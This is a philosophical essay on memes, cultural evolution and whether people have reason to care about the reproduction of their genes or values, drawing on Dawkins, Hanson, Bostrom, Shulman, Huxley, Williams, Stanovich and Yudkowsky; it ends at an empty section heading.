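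Dawkins's solution is to define the meme more narrowly. Biologists who accept Darwin's theory have different versions of it, and Darwin himself would hardly recognise some of them. Dawkins proposes that the meme is only what everyone who understands the theory has in common. If some people believe one component but not another, and other people believe the reverse, the two components are separate memes.

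Dawkins's definition lets an idea count as copied even when only part of it is passed on. Suppose a teacher tells her pupils to question authority because authorities make mistakes, and to question their own opinions for the same reason. Twenty years later, all of them question authority, but only three question their own opinions. By Dawkins's definition, the first half of her lesson spread perfectly. She might reasonably think the lesson failed, since people who learn only the first half can become insufferable.

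Sometimes a change helps an idea spread. Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but nearly everyone now sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins suggests that the *s* and *k* sounds in "sake" carry across a crowded room, so a child who doesn't know the words picks up the wrong ones. Burns probably wouldn't have minded, but a philosopher probably would mind if an argument of theirs became popular because people dropped its main qualification.

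Similarity alone may not show that one idea is a copy of another. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber (2000) argues that one item can help cause another very similar one without passing on its content. Suppose a teacher gives a pupil the first line of a proof and she works out the rest. Her proof matches his, and he prompted it, but she got most of it by reasoning. To count her proof as a copy of his, he has to show that its content came from him.

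For someone who wants her ideas to live on, another person's version counts as a copy only if it keeps the parts she cares about and that person got those parts from her, directly or through others. Such copies are much rarer than mentions of her name. Different authors will also count different things as copies, because they care about different parts of their ideas.

### The colour purple

Even an accurate count of copies can mislead. In Hanson's *On Evolved Values*, a person's actions lead more and more people to use the colour purple. Hanson says she probably isn't winning at cultural evolution if the habits and traits that led her to promote purple are becoming rarer than their rivals. Once they have declined far enough, the use of purple will stop growing and will probably decline too.

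A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a thousand enthusiasts each persuade ten people to wear purple for life, none of whom persuades anyone else. Purple goes from no wearers to 10,000 in one generation. But if every ten enthusiasts leave only eight successors, then after ten more generations there are only 1,000 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 107, enthusiasts and about 1,070 wearers.

A person who wants an idea to last should care whether she also passes on whatever makes people teach it. This is not an objection to spreading ideas, because she can do it without having children, as celibate orders do when they train their recruits to recruit. Hanson accepts that someone might not care about winning in the long run and be content to achieve what she values now. He warns only that people like her will then make up a shrinking share of the future, which is part of his wider argument that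 the values that last are those that reproduce.

### Because it is true, or because it is mine

Most people who work to spread an idea would say they do it because the idea is true or would do some good. A doctor who campaigns for hand-washing wants fewer patients to die. She needs the idea to spread, and may count the hospitals that adopt it, but adoption matters to her only as a way to prevent deaths. If a new study showed that hand-washing was useless, she would have no reason to promote it and a strong reason to tell everyone to stop.

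A rival might instead want his method to spread because it is his, and he would see the same study only as an obstacle. If another doctor independently publishes an identical method and the whole world adopts it from her, the hand-washing campaigner should be delighted, but the rival has lost. Only the rival's motive makes replication itself the reason for acting. People claim the campaigner's motive far more often, but many have some of each, and plenty of scientists who love the truth have also been bitter about who got the credit.

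A person can care about an idea because it is their own without being vain. One of the last speakers of a dying language may want her grandchildren to learn it because it was her mother's, even if she doesn't think it is better than Spanish. Her wish seems reasonable. But she wants the language to stay alive among people who matter to her, and she might care very little whether it had 5,000 speakers or 50,000. That difference would matter a great deal to her if her aim were to spread the language as an idea.

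Spreading memes for its own sake also permits some ugly methods. Dawkins notes that memes compete for people's time and attention, and for library shelves. He also says that nothing is more lethal to some memes than a tendency to look for evidence. A teacher who cared only about how many people held his ideas would have a reason to get his rivals' books off the shelves and to discourage his pupils from checking what he told them. If he wanted his pupils to believe the truth, he would have a reason to keep those books available and encourage his pupils to check.

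### The celibate teacher

A man of thirty must choose between marrying and joining a celibate teaching order. Dawkins suggests that celibacy could help a meme spread, even though a gene for celibacy would normally die out. If marriage takes up time and attention that a priest would otherwise spend influencing his flock, a religion with unmarried priests may win more followers.

Suppose our teacher will have a thousand pupils over his career, and one in twenty will adopt his outlook for life. If he stays single, he will have 50 followers. If marriage reduces his influence by a third, he will have about 33, and three children who all follow him would bring the total to 36. If he aims at meme-spread, he should therefore join the order. He should marry instead if he lost fewer than three followers by having a family.

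If he should aim to spread his genes, it seems he should marry and have the three children. But he could also spread his genes through his relatives, and there is some evidence that monks do. Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits*, surveyed 530 households of Amdo Tibetans in western China, where families used to send some of their sons to the monastery. Men with a monk for a brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers were not monks. Monks don't inherit from their parents, so their brothers may have had more property to start a family with.

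That difference is large, but it may not make up for the children the monk gives up. Von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023) point out in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits* that if one of two sons becomes a monk, his brother has 1.75 times the usual number of children, whereas two married sons would together have had twice the usual number. Hamilton's rule extends the calculation to larger families. The calculation here sets the number of children the monk gives up at 1, and generously assumes that he causes the whole difference and that each brother gains equally.

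| Brothers who marry | Their total gain | Gain as the parents weigh it | Gain as the monk weighs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.125 |

Celibacy is advantageous where the gain is more than 1. Parents are equally related to all their sons, so they benefit overall with two married sons. The monk has to discount his brothers' gains by half, so he needs three married brothers. Micheletti and colleagues' mathematical model likewise predicts more celibacy when parents decide than when sons do, and none if monks abstain without making their brothers more competitive. Few of the families in their survey can have been big enough in recent decades, because the government limited them to three children from the late 1980s.

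Micheletti and colleagues also found that fathers with a monk son had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as fathers without one, which would answer the objection if it held up. Von Pein and colleagues doubt this result because the comparison included men with only one son, who rarely send him to a monastery and may have had fewer grandchildren for other reasons. They could not check this because the public data left out some of the variables they needed.

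*Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices* (Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace, 2026) compared 352 societies and found religious celibacy mainly in monogamous ones where people inherit wealth, especially land. The link with monogamy was clearer than the link with land. One would expect this pattern if families used monasteries to avoid dividing their property. But the comparison doesn't include how many children the relatives of monks and nuns had, so it can't show that celibacy spread anyone's genes.

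A teacher who wants to spread his genes should therefore marry, unless he has several brothers who would have more children if he stayed single. If he wants to spread his ideas, he should join the order. If he wants his pupils to understand the world, he has to ask whether what he teaches is true, and he might prefer ten pupils who argue with him to fifty who repeat what he says.

Someone who gives genes and memes equal standing has the harder task of saying how many followers make up for a child. A child inherits half of a parent's genome, but there is no comparable way to measure what fraction of a teacher's outlook a pupil has adopted. The fact that genes and memes are both copied doesn't establish how much one is worth relative to the other.

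## The argument that only values which reproduce will last

A person who doesn't value reproduction for its own sake may still have to care about it. Suppose a woman wants people to be kind to animals, in the year 2500 as much as now. She won't be alive then to persuade them, so Hanson argues that she has a reason to care about which people and cultures reproduce.

1. People in the far future will promote a value only if they hold it.
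2. They will exist and hold it only if it travels with traits that reproduce, through birth or through teaching.
3. So anyone who wants a value promoted in the far future has a reason to favour adaptive values, meaning those that tend to increase the long-run reproduction of whatever carries them.

A value can last without making anyone more fertile. For example, kindness to animals might survive because a church teaches it, and the church might survive because its members have large families.

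### Reproduction as a means

Hanson gives his most careful version of the argument in *Neo Social Darwinism*. Someone who wants to promote a goal long after her death must do something now that either lasts or brings about other things that last, and what lasts must promote her goal. If her goal is kindness to animals, for example, she might found a school to train teachers who will promote it. Natural selection, of cultures as well as genes, is our main account of which things last and what they promote, so Hanson thinks she should consult it when choosing what to do. He adds that because she cares about the goal now, people like her are the most likely to care about it later, so a common way to promote it is to help bring about more people like her.

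He thinks other ways to influence the distant future, such as living for a very long time, making durable objects or signing long-term contracts, currently have little long-term effect. Founding a religion or a movement might work better, but he counts that as part of cultural evolution.

The first step has exceptions, because some achievements last even if nobody values them. The eradication of smallpox has benefited everyone born since, including people who have never heard of the disease. Hanson claims only that his argument holds for most X, and it fits kindness to animals better than the eradication of smallpox, because that kindness continues only if people keep practicing it.

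Hanson says that selection serves here only as a means and doesn't limit what X can be. This is more modest than the position he leaned towards in his essay on origins, where success in selection became a person's core value. But he expects the difference to be hard to see in practice, because evolutionary considerations will affect almost every plan for promoting X and people are bad at telling their most important means from their ends. Evolving well will therefore "seem a lot like an ultimate end". People may feel that way, as misers do about money, but the woman can still find out whether it is a means or an end for her by asking whether she would go on favouring large families if she learned that they made people crueller.

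Treating reproduction as a means also changes what the argument permits. Hanson knows that earlier social Darwinists, whose name he has adopted, discussed colonisation, race laws and forced sterilisation. He answers that an evolutionary analysis doesn't obviously recommend war, racism or genocide, because they invite retaliation and censure, the victims might have made better allies, and a culture may do well to keep its principles even when it could gain by betraying them. He admits he can't guarantee that it never will. Someone whose X is kindness has a better reason to refuse, since a massacre would defeat her purpose, but someone whose X is the supremacy of his own people lacks that reason and could use Hanson's argument to plan for it.

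### What descendants will want

In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know directly and abstractly that they simply value having more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing predictions he knows. Selection favours creatures that behave as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants relative to their rivals, at least in the environments where they evolved. Humans have behaved this way because of various habits and desires, such as lust, hunger and tenderness towards babies, without needing to think about descendants. These desires can become less effective at producing descendants when conditions change, as lust did once people had reliable contraception. A creature that simply wants more descendants can work out how to have them in surroundings its ancestors never met.

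He thinks this will happen in any society that leaves room for selection. If mobs punish everyone who breaks their norms, selection will favour people who please mobs. If a democratic world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour people who gain influence over that government, and under an autocrat it will favour people who please the autocrat. He also doesn't think it matters much whether individuals reproduce separately or whole communities reproduce as units.

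The doubtful step is from behaving as if one wanted descendants to actually wanting them. A father who loves his baby doesn't have to calculate anything, and he is harder to talk out of his love than out of a theory. Selection might keep adding such desires. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) expects that if present conditions lasted long enough, people would evolve an aversion to contraceptives and a strong desire for big families. They could then have many children without forming the general aim of having descendants. Hanson's prediction is more plausible if conditions keep changing, because the general aim would still lead people to reproduce after each new desire had stopped doing so.

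Hanson also asks whether civilisation is better off when people do good at the expense of their own reproduction, if this means more good acts today but fewer in the future. Someone who builds a useful bridge helps civilisation, but if the effort reduces the long-run reproduction of whatever led her to build it, there will be fewer such builders later. Sometimes civilisation probably is better off. A childless woman who invents a vaccine may do more good than ten generations of people with her temperament would have done, and children who read about her may take up medicine.

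### Births and retention

Small differences in fertility add up quickly. Imagine two groups of a million people each, in which women have an average of 1.6 and 2.4 children. Each child has two parents, so if every child survives and nobody changes sides, the groups change by factors of 0.8 and 1.2 per generation. After *n* generations the ratio between them is

(1.2 / 0.8)ⁿ = 1.5ⁿ

which comes to about 58 to 1 after ten generations, or roughly 250 to 300 years.

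This assumes that all children keep their parents' values. If women have *f* children on average and a share *s* of those children keep the values, the group changes by a factor of

(f / 2) × s

per generation. With 2.4 children and 60 per cent retention, the factor is 0.72, so the more fertile group shrinks, and shrinks faster than its rival. It would have to keep five children in six just to maintain its size.

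If all the children who leave join the first group, that group grows for two generations, to about 1.37 million, before it starts to decline.

| What the second group's children do | First group after ten generations | Second group after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| All keep their parents' values | 107,000 | 6.2 million |
| 40 per cent leave and join neither group | 107,000 | 37,000 |
| 40 per cent leave and join the first group | 527,000 | 37,000 |

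In the last row, the less fertile group ends up 14 times as large as the other, mainly by passing its values to the other group's children. It can't do this forever, because as the more fertile group runs out of children to convert, both groups shrink.

These figures are invented, but real groups face the same trade-off. Bostrom gives the example of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that has grown despite losing many members, because its women had nine children on average, according to a 1985 study. At that rate, a group grows as long as it keeps more than two children in nine. A celibate order can hold steady without any births if each member recruits one successor.

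So whether a value lasts depends on how many children its holders have, how many people keep it, and how many others adopt it. The woman who cares about animals might do more for them in the long run by making her outlook easier to pass on than by having a fourth child, who may reject it.

### Cultural drift

Hanson has recently become convinced that modern culture is failing this test. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview with a host called Ivan, he argues that people have damaged the process that he thinks made our species successful. Ivan quotes Hanson's explanation at length in a follow-up essay, *Considerations on Cultural Drift*.

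Cultures improve by natural selection when there are many different ones and the worse ones die out or copy the better ones. Hanson thinks there has to be enough variety, and strong enough selection, to keep up with changes in the environment and with a culture's own random changes. Technology and business still have enough of both, because one firm can try a new method and go bankrupt if it fails. Norms about marriage, children and status are harder to test, because a family can't easily change them on its own.

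Hanson thinks modern conditions are bad for this second kind of evolution. The world economy has been doubling in less than twenty years, so the environment is changing fast. Activists push for large changes in norms, mostly for reasons unrelated to whether the changes are adaptive. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have given way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single elite culture across the world. With peace, health and wealth, cultures rarely die, so the main selection pressure left is differences in fertility, which take centuries to work. Norms therefore change with little to keep them adaptive, which Hanson calls cultural drift. He sees falling birth rates as the clearest symptom. He predicts that the population will decline, that innovation will stop in fifty to a hundred years, and that descendants of insular, fertile groups such as the Amish and the Haredim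 (ultra-Orthodox Jews) will eventually repopulate the earth.

That prediction extends a trend a very long way. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* discusses a 2024 talk in which Hanson said that the Amish and Mennonites were doubling every twenty years. At that rate, a group of 400,000 would number 13 billion after 300 years. One commenter thinks that as the Amish population grew, liberal groups would split off and eventually become the majority. That would be a fall in retention, and it seems quite likely, since it is easier to keep children away from the wider culture while the Amish are a minority.

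The claim about innovation is also uncertain. The interviewer points out that the economist Charles Jones, whose model Hanson cites, said his results were "not a forecast". Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, think specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson answers that in the best models and data, innovation still falls as population falls, though he accepts that cheap enough human-level AI could keep the economy growing. He may well be right that innovation will fall, since fewer people probably means fewer inventors, but it takes much more evidence to show that it will stop.

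Even if Hanson is right about the facts, his argument still needs a reason why they are bad. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* makes this objection well. It argues that if the Amish replace liberal societies, selection is working as it should, and that what Hanson fears losing, such as liberality and innovation, is just what people inside the present culture happen to value. Hanson replied in the comments that he is indeed appealing to what those people value. He said that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to prevent its fall and its replacement by a Christian one, and that he takes the outside view only to show people that their culture is in danger. He added that the fall of such a global culture would probably be widely destructive.

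This reply is right, and it shows that being maladaptive isn't what makes the loss bad. A cruel culture that was dying out for lack of children would be just as maladaptive, and most people would be glad to see it disappear.

Preventing the loss would be difficult. The interviewer considers paying for more unusual communities to form, but their children would join the main culture unless the communities were very insular, and people hate cults. Hanson worries in particular that future cultures will discard truth-seeking. The interviewer suggests building monasteries to preserve it, as people have done for such things before. This would be far easier than repairing cultural evolution as a whole.

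### Losing a value in order to save it

Predicting that some values will prevail does not justify them. If the woman learned that cruelty to animals was going to prevail, she would have a reason to resist it sooner, but no reason to become cruel. Hanson has a reply to G. E. Moore's argument against defining goodness in natural terms, but his instrumental argument doesn't need that reply because it takes X as given.

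A harder problem arises when X itself is what makes a culture shrink. Hanson accepts that there is a trade-off between promoting values that probably won't last and promoting adaptation. Imagine that the church with the large families offers to adopt the woman's teaching if she drops her objection to eating meat. She guesses that her strict version has a 2 per cent chance of lasting 300 years and the milder one a 30 per cent chance, and she thinks the milder one would be worth half as much. The comparison is

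0.02 × 1 = 0.02 against 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15

so she should accept. But suppose the church will agree only to "be kind to animals when it costs nothing". If she thinks that is worthless, then the probability of its lasting makes no difference. She would have helped a sentence to survive, but nothing she cared about.

*Considerations on Cultural Drift* describes a related worry about circular reasoning: our culture is dying because it is maladapted, and we want to save parts of it in defiance of selection, but that defiance is killing it. The problem goes away if the parts we want to save can be separated from the parts that are killing the culture. People could keep free inquiry and give up another habit that lowers fertility, such as very long education, though they may find that free inquiry led them to value long education.

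Making a cherished value part of a culture that otherwise adapts has its own risk, because the value may be changed too. Suppose a community with a high birth rate holds free inquiry sacred, and its scholars start to question the beliefs that keep its young people from leaving. The community then has a motive to define inquiry more narrowly, perhaps as the study of engineering. After several such changes, its members may still praise free inquiry even though nobody practises it.

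The woman's percentages were guesses, and it would be hard to improve them. Hanson has suggested that because cultural selection is now working so badly, conscious analysis is unusually good at finding ways to be more adaptive. But weak selection also means that people who guess wrong won't discover their mistake for a long time. Hanson offers his book *Age of Em* as evidence that the distant future can be predicted. The book forecasts a distant society in detail, but we don't yet know whether the forecast is right.

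Two of Hanson's claims are also in tension. He advises people to work with selection so that their values last, yet he predicts that our distant descendants will mainly value having descendants. If so, kindness to animals will eventually survive only where it helps people reproduce, and the woman's compromise with the church will only have delayed its loss. In a note added to *On Evolved Values*, Hanson allows that there may be many equilibria, and that in some of them maximising reproduction would also serve other values people want, but he adds that such an equilibrium might be hard to maintain and might drift. His argument therefore seems strongest over a few centuries, when differences in reproduction have had time to matter and values the woman would recognise may still survive.

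### Caring mainly about the near future

Many people don't care what anyone will value in 2500. Hanson concedes in *Neo Social Darwinism* that few people care much about the future after they are gone, especially about things that won't affect their children or grandchildren. He replies by asking how one would advise a drug addict who seeks only immediate pleasure and will plausibly die within months.

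Most of us would tell an addict to stop, largely because he will probably want the years he is losing. A woman who cares about her grandchildren but nobody born after them won't be alive in 2500 to regret it. If she is making a mistake, it is a moral one about how much distant people matter, and comparing her with an addict doesn't show that she is making it.

She might accept that distant people matter and still not mind whether they share her values. Perhaps she only wants them to be well fed and free. Hanson can answer that their freedom is her X, and that it too will need defenders in 2500. That seems right, so his argument applies to anyone with definite wishes for the far future, even unselfish ones, but not to someone whose concern ends with her grandchildren.

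Selection also matters much less over short periods. After two generations, the more fertile group in the earlier example outnumbers the other by only 2.25 to 1, even with perfect retention. A campaigner who wants better treatment of animals within fifty years should probably spend her time on persuasion and law.

Hanson admits that people who justify their actions by evolutionary effects in the distant future may be making excuses for what they want to do anyway. He says the same suspicion applies to any framework that appeals to distant outcomes, which is true, but is a reason to be suspicious of all such frameworks.

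### Reproducing first and enjoying it later

An argument by Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run future, weakens Hanson's prediction about what descendants will want. Shulman imagines two civilisations that start colonising an empty universe at about the same time. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, while the Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives. Shulman points out that the Locusts would gain little by spending nothing on happiness, because the Eudaimonians can also expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies accessible to them, and only then spend resources on good lives.

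Waiting could put the Eudaimonians at only a tiny disadvantage. Their self-replicating probes would need to carry only some extra instructions about what to do at the end. Shulman suggests that these might slow travel by one part in a trillion, so the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind in the time the Locusts travelled ten billion light years. Chance differences in the distances between stars would affect their progress more.

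Selection acts on what creatures do, so a creature that reproduces for the sake of something else leaves as many descendants as one that values reproduction for its own sake, as long as the two behave alike. Selection therefore need not eliminate every other value held for its own sake, provided those who hold such values are willing to reproduce first and pursue them later.

Shulman's example has two features that make waiting easier. The race ends, because the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach. If the race went on forever, even a disadvantage of one part in a trillion would eventually be decisive. The probes can also compare spare copies of their instructions and correct errors, so their original purpose is unlikely to change on the way. Hanson agreed that the strategy could work but said it needed a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied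 that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

Human families have neither advantage. No generation can be sure the competition is over, and values change as parents pass them on. If a community told its children for ten generations to have large families so that their descendants could devote themselves to music, it would probably keep the goal of large families and forget the music. Other values also tend to take up more than a trillionth of a family's resources. Parents who want to pass on a love of music have to pay for a piano and spend time listening to practice, and they may have fewer children as a result.

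But a value that slightly slows a group's growth can still last over the periods most people care about. If a musical community grows 1 per cent more slowly per generation than its neighbours, they will outgrow it by only about 10 per cent in ten generations. The difference becomes overwhelming only after something like a thousand generations, or 25,000 years, and much else is likely to change in that time.

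### Stopping selection or steering it

Hanson sees only one way to avoid the future he predicts in *On Evolved Values*, which is to stop evolution or nearly stop it. A strong government covering the whole civilisation would have to prevent the changes that let some features reproduce more than others. He doubts that this would be worth doing. It would work only until the civilisation met aliens who had kept evolving and expanding, and he fears that a static civilisation in a changing universe would slowly decay while clinging to its old values.

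Bostrom had already proposed a less drastic remedy in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He describes futures in which unguided evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. In one of them, people who do nothing but work outcompete those who spend time on play, art and friendship. Bostrom argues that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes what selection rewards. He uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could take many forms, including a democratic world government.

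A tax or a subsidy could steer selection without stopping it. People would still vary, and some would still leave more descendants than others, but a valued way of life could cost its followers less. Modest measures could have large effects. If cheaper housing raised the first group's fertility from 1.6 to 2.2 children per woman, the ratio between the two groups after ten generations would be about 2.4 to 1 instead of 58 to 1.

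Hanson's example of a democratic world government raises a difficulty for Bostrom's remedy. If the government decides which ways of life to support, selection will favour people who are good at winning its support, and after enough generations they may be running it. The remedy therefore depends on an agency that can keep its aims steady for a very long time, which is close to the problem the remedy was meant to solve.

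The agency would also need to have good aims at the start. Governments that tried to direct human reproduction in the twentieth century sterilised many thousands of people against their will. Paying for housing is a very different policy, but a body able to steer selection worldwide could choose either, and its victims would have nowhere else to go. Even so, people who dislike where selection is heading may decide to accept some of that risk. When Hanson polled his Twitter followers, however, only 10 per cent favoured policies that resist Darwinian outcomes, though his followers are not a random sample.

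## The view that agents owe evolution nothing

Bostrom's proposal to steer selection assumes that people may judge selection's results and find them bad. The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, went further in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, arguing that society makes moral progress by resisting natural selection.

### Huxley's garden

In the part of the lecture reprinted as *Ethics Opposes the Biological Struggle for Existence*, Huxley rejects the view, held by some of his contemporaries, that the struggle for existence would improve society because it had improved plants and animals. He traces this mistake to the word "fittest", which sounds like "best" but means only best adapted to present conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, he says, the fittest plants there might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that colour snow red. He accepts that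 moral feelings evolved but points out that immoral ones did too, so a thief follows nature as much as a philanthropist does.

Huxley argues that in the struggle for existence, the strong push the weak aside. Acting ethically, in his view, means restraining oneself and helping others, with the aim of "fitting" as many as possible to survive. He concludes that society should combat the struggle rather than imitate it or run away from it.

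Huxley (1894), in the *Prolegomena* to *Evolution and Ethics*, compares civilisation to a walled garden. Outside the wall, plants compete, and those that suit the conditions survive. Inside, the gardener changes the conditions to suit the plants he wants, giving each one space and protecting it from frost. If he stopped, weeds would choke his plants, and in a century or two little of the garden would remain except foundations.

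The comparison also shows that opposing selection isn't good in itself. A gardener can grow foxgloves to poison a neighbour, and even a kind gardener kills weeds. Huxley's society is better than the struggle for existence only because it serves the ideal that as many people as possible should survive, and that ideal needs its own defence.

Huxley also goes too far when he says that virtue is opposed "in all respects" to what brings success in the struggle for existence. By his own account, the philanthropist follows nature too. Hamilton later explained how selection can favour helping relatives. A mother who feeds her baby, for example, does the right thing and also raises her fitness.

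The critic Leslie Stephen replied within months in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, where he feared that humanity would lose a fight against the whole of nature. Huxley expected human instincts to remain a powerful enemy as long as the world lasts. But he pointed out that people had turned the wolf's relatives into sheepdogs, and he thought they ought to be able to do something about their own savagery.

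### Williams's harsher verdict

Huxley complained that nature is morally indifferent. The evolutionary biologist George C. Williams thought this was too kind, and in *Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective* (1988) he accuses nature of "gross immorality". He means that natural selection systematically produces results he finds repugnant, without anyone intending them. Pacifists can call a war immoral on the same grounds, even if nobody started it out of malice.

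His evidence is a long list of things animals do to each other. Sarah Hrdy studied langurs, monkeys that often live in groups with several related females and one dominant male. A male who takes over a group may kill unweaned infants fathered by another male, because their mothers may not ovulate while nursing. A mother's female relatives often help her fight him, but if he kills her infant, she soon comes into heat and mates with him. Selection doesn't stop this, because a mother whose son takes over a group gains grandchildren if he does the same.

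Williams also compares killing among animals with murder among people. In Houston, which he took to be the most murderous big city in America, there were about three murders a year per 10,000 residents. An observer would have to watch ten residents for three centuries to have a good chance of seeing one. Biologists who watch a wild population carefully for a thousand hours usually record a death from fighting. The comparison is rough, since a biologist may be watching a whole colony at once. But even watching a hundred animals for a thousand hours amounts to only about eleven animal-years, and at Houston's rate one would expect 0.003 murders in that time.

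Williams then argues that people have "no conceivable justification" for caring about the long-run spread of their genes. A person's particular combination of genes has never existed before, and it matters greatly to her because it guides her development and helps keep her alive. But the "interest" of each gene is only its average success over many bodies and generations, and she received her genes by chance.

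The weaker part of this argument is that people get their genes by chance. They also get their parents and their first language by chance, and it is reasonable to care about both. The stronger part is that a gene can become more common without improving the agent's life or anyone else's.

The biologist Gunther Stent objected that rebelling against one's own genes is a contradiction. Williams replies that people do it whenever they dye their hair or have their tonsils out. Resisting the spread of one's genes over many generations is even less of a contradiction, because that spread has less to do with the person who carries them.

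He is less convincing when he says we should be suspicious of attitudes that come from family life and group loyalty because they serve narrow genetic self-interest. The theologian John Cobb (1988) disagrees in *Befriending an Amoral Nature*, arguing that concern for one's kin isn't inherently evil and that we should try to extend the feeling of kinship to all of humanity. A father's love is good for his daughter whatever its evolutionary cause, though he should be suspicious of it when he is about to give her a job that someone else would do better.

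An agent who owes evolution nothing has no duty to oppose it either. Someone who resolved always to do the opposite of what selection favours would still be basing her aims on fitness, and she would have to neglect her children.

### Siding with the vehicle

Dawkins ends the main argument of *The Selfish Gene* by claiming that humans, alone on earth, can rebel against the "tyranny of the selfish replicators" and could even cultivate a disinterested altruism that has never existed in nature. But he also describes us as machines built by genes and cultured by memes, so it isn't obvious where our power to rebel comes from.

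In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich uses Dawkins's word "vehicle" for an organism, which carries genes and deals with the world around it. He finds it horrifying that vehicles like us exist because they were good at getting genes copied, but he doesn't conclude that we have to keep spreading them.

Blackmore, in her review of *The Robot's Rebellion*, describes how Stanovich thinks vehicles came to have goals of their own. The genes of a bacterium may fix exactly how it behaves in given circumstances. That works badly for an animal that lives a long time and meets many new situations. Stanovich compares such animals to a robot on Mars. Engineers can't steer the robot from Earth because signals take too long to arrive, so they give it general goals and enough intelligence to pursue them by itself. Genes likewise influence a person's behaviour mostly by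 shaping a brain that wants certain things and can work out how to get them.

A vehicle with general goals can achieve them without copying its genes. Stanovich's examples include contraception, according to *Prospect*'s review, *what drives the human*. A couple on the pill have inherited a desire for sex that selection favoured because it led to children. They get pleasure and closeness from satisfying it, and not having children may also give them the years they need to train as doctors.

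If a couple has two fewer children than they otherwise would have, each parent passes on one genome's worth less DNA. That is a large loss of fitness, but their genes don't suffer from it, because nothing matters to a gene. Stanovich describes a conflict between the interests of genes and those of their vehicles, the organisms that carry them. Only the vehicles have interests in the ordinary sense, which is probably the best reason to favor theirs.

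Keith Stanovich (2007) says in an interview that after rebelling against their genes, people still have to decide how to deal with being hosts for memes. Ideas can be even worse for their hosts than genes. *Break the shackles of genes and memes and escape to utopia*, a review in *Times Higher Education*, points out that an idea of martyrdom can spread even if it kills people before they are old enough to have children.

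Stanovich distinguishes the ideas people absorb without thinking, such as the religion of their childhood, from those they accept after reflection. Deliberate thought can help someone resist fatty food, but Stanovich doesn't always trust it over gut feeling. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn wants to help his enslaved friend Jim escape but feels guilty about it because of what slave-owning society has taught him. Stanovich thinks Huck should follow his gut sympathy for Jim rather than the moral rule behind his guilt, which is a meme he never examined.

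Blackmore accepts most of this but asks why we should put the vehicle's interests first. Someone might instead prioritize the whole ecosystem, the survival of the human species, or great science and literature.

The answer depends on what siding with the vehicle means. If it means looking after one's own body and happiness, it is hard to believe the implication that a woman who drowns while saving a stranger's child has betrayed herself. Stanovich's definition of the rebellion is broader: he wants people to set "their own autonomous goals". On that reading she has done nothing wrong, but neither has someone who puts a forest before her own comfort. The rebellion then frees people from an aim but gives them no guidance on what to aim at instead. The blog Scattered Thoughts makes this complaint in its notes on the book, concluding that the book explains little about how to choose goals.

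### Nobody to obey

In *An Alien God*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that evolution has no ruler, though talk of rebelling against it suggests one. He gives the example of old elephants, which starve when their last set of teeth falls out. They won't breed again, so dying painlessly wouldn't reduce their fitness. A human official who controlled their deaths could easily be persuaded to make them painless, since this would require so little, but with natural selection, Yudkowsky writes, "There's no one to argue with."

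Evolution is not someone people can argue with or disobey, so a couple using contraception are not defying anyone. Williams knows this and calls his enemy a mindless fool, but words like "enemy" and "tyranny" can still make contraception sound like disobedience.

In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky uses a screwdriver to argue that an object's purposes are in the minds of the people who made it or use it. The designer meant the screwdriver to turn screws, a murderer may buy it as a weapon, and a child who finds it may use it as a chisel. The screwdriver itself contains only its shape. This is a reply to believers in natural purposes, who might say that no mind is needed because a purpose is built into our bodies.

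No one designed human taste buds. Ancestors who liked sugar and fat left more descendants when calories were scarce. People today have the same taste buds, but ice cream is now plentiful and following their tastes may lower their fitness. Someone trying to maximise her fitness would refuse a biscuit unless she was starving. People eat biscuits because they like them, which is why Yudkowsky, using a phrase from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, says that organisms carry out adaptations rather than maximise fitness. He leaves the meaning of eating chocolate to each person's own moral philosophy.

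This raises the question of why selection didn't produce people who wanted only to spread their genes. Yudkowsky thinks such a creature is possible in principle. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, he imagines one that eats only because eating helps it reproduce. A grandmother of this kind would look after her grandchildren until she consumed more than she contributed, and then kill herself.

Animals' brains couldn't foresee that eating sugar in autumn would give them the fat to survive the winter, mate in spring and have offspring in summer. It was much simpler for sugar to taste good immediately. When our ancestors became able to make long-term plans, they planned for things they already enjoyed. Selection for fitness alone therefore left people with what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire", including wanting food, loving their children, enjoying music and learning for its own sake.

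A woman who wants to be true to what evolution gave her will find many desires, not a single aim. She may love her children strongly and have no wish to increase the frequency of her genes. Yudkowsky is glad of this variety, partly because he thinks a universe full of efficient replicators would be dull. But having a desire doesn't make it a good one, and some evolved desires are nasty, such as the desire for revenge.

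### What does the rebelling?

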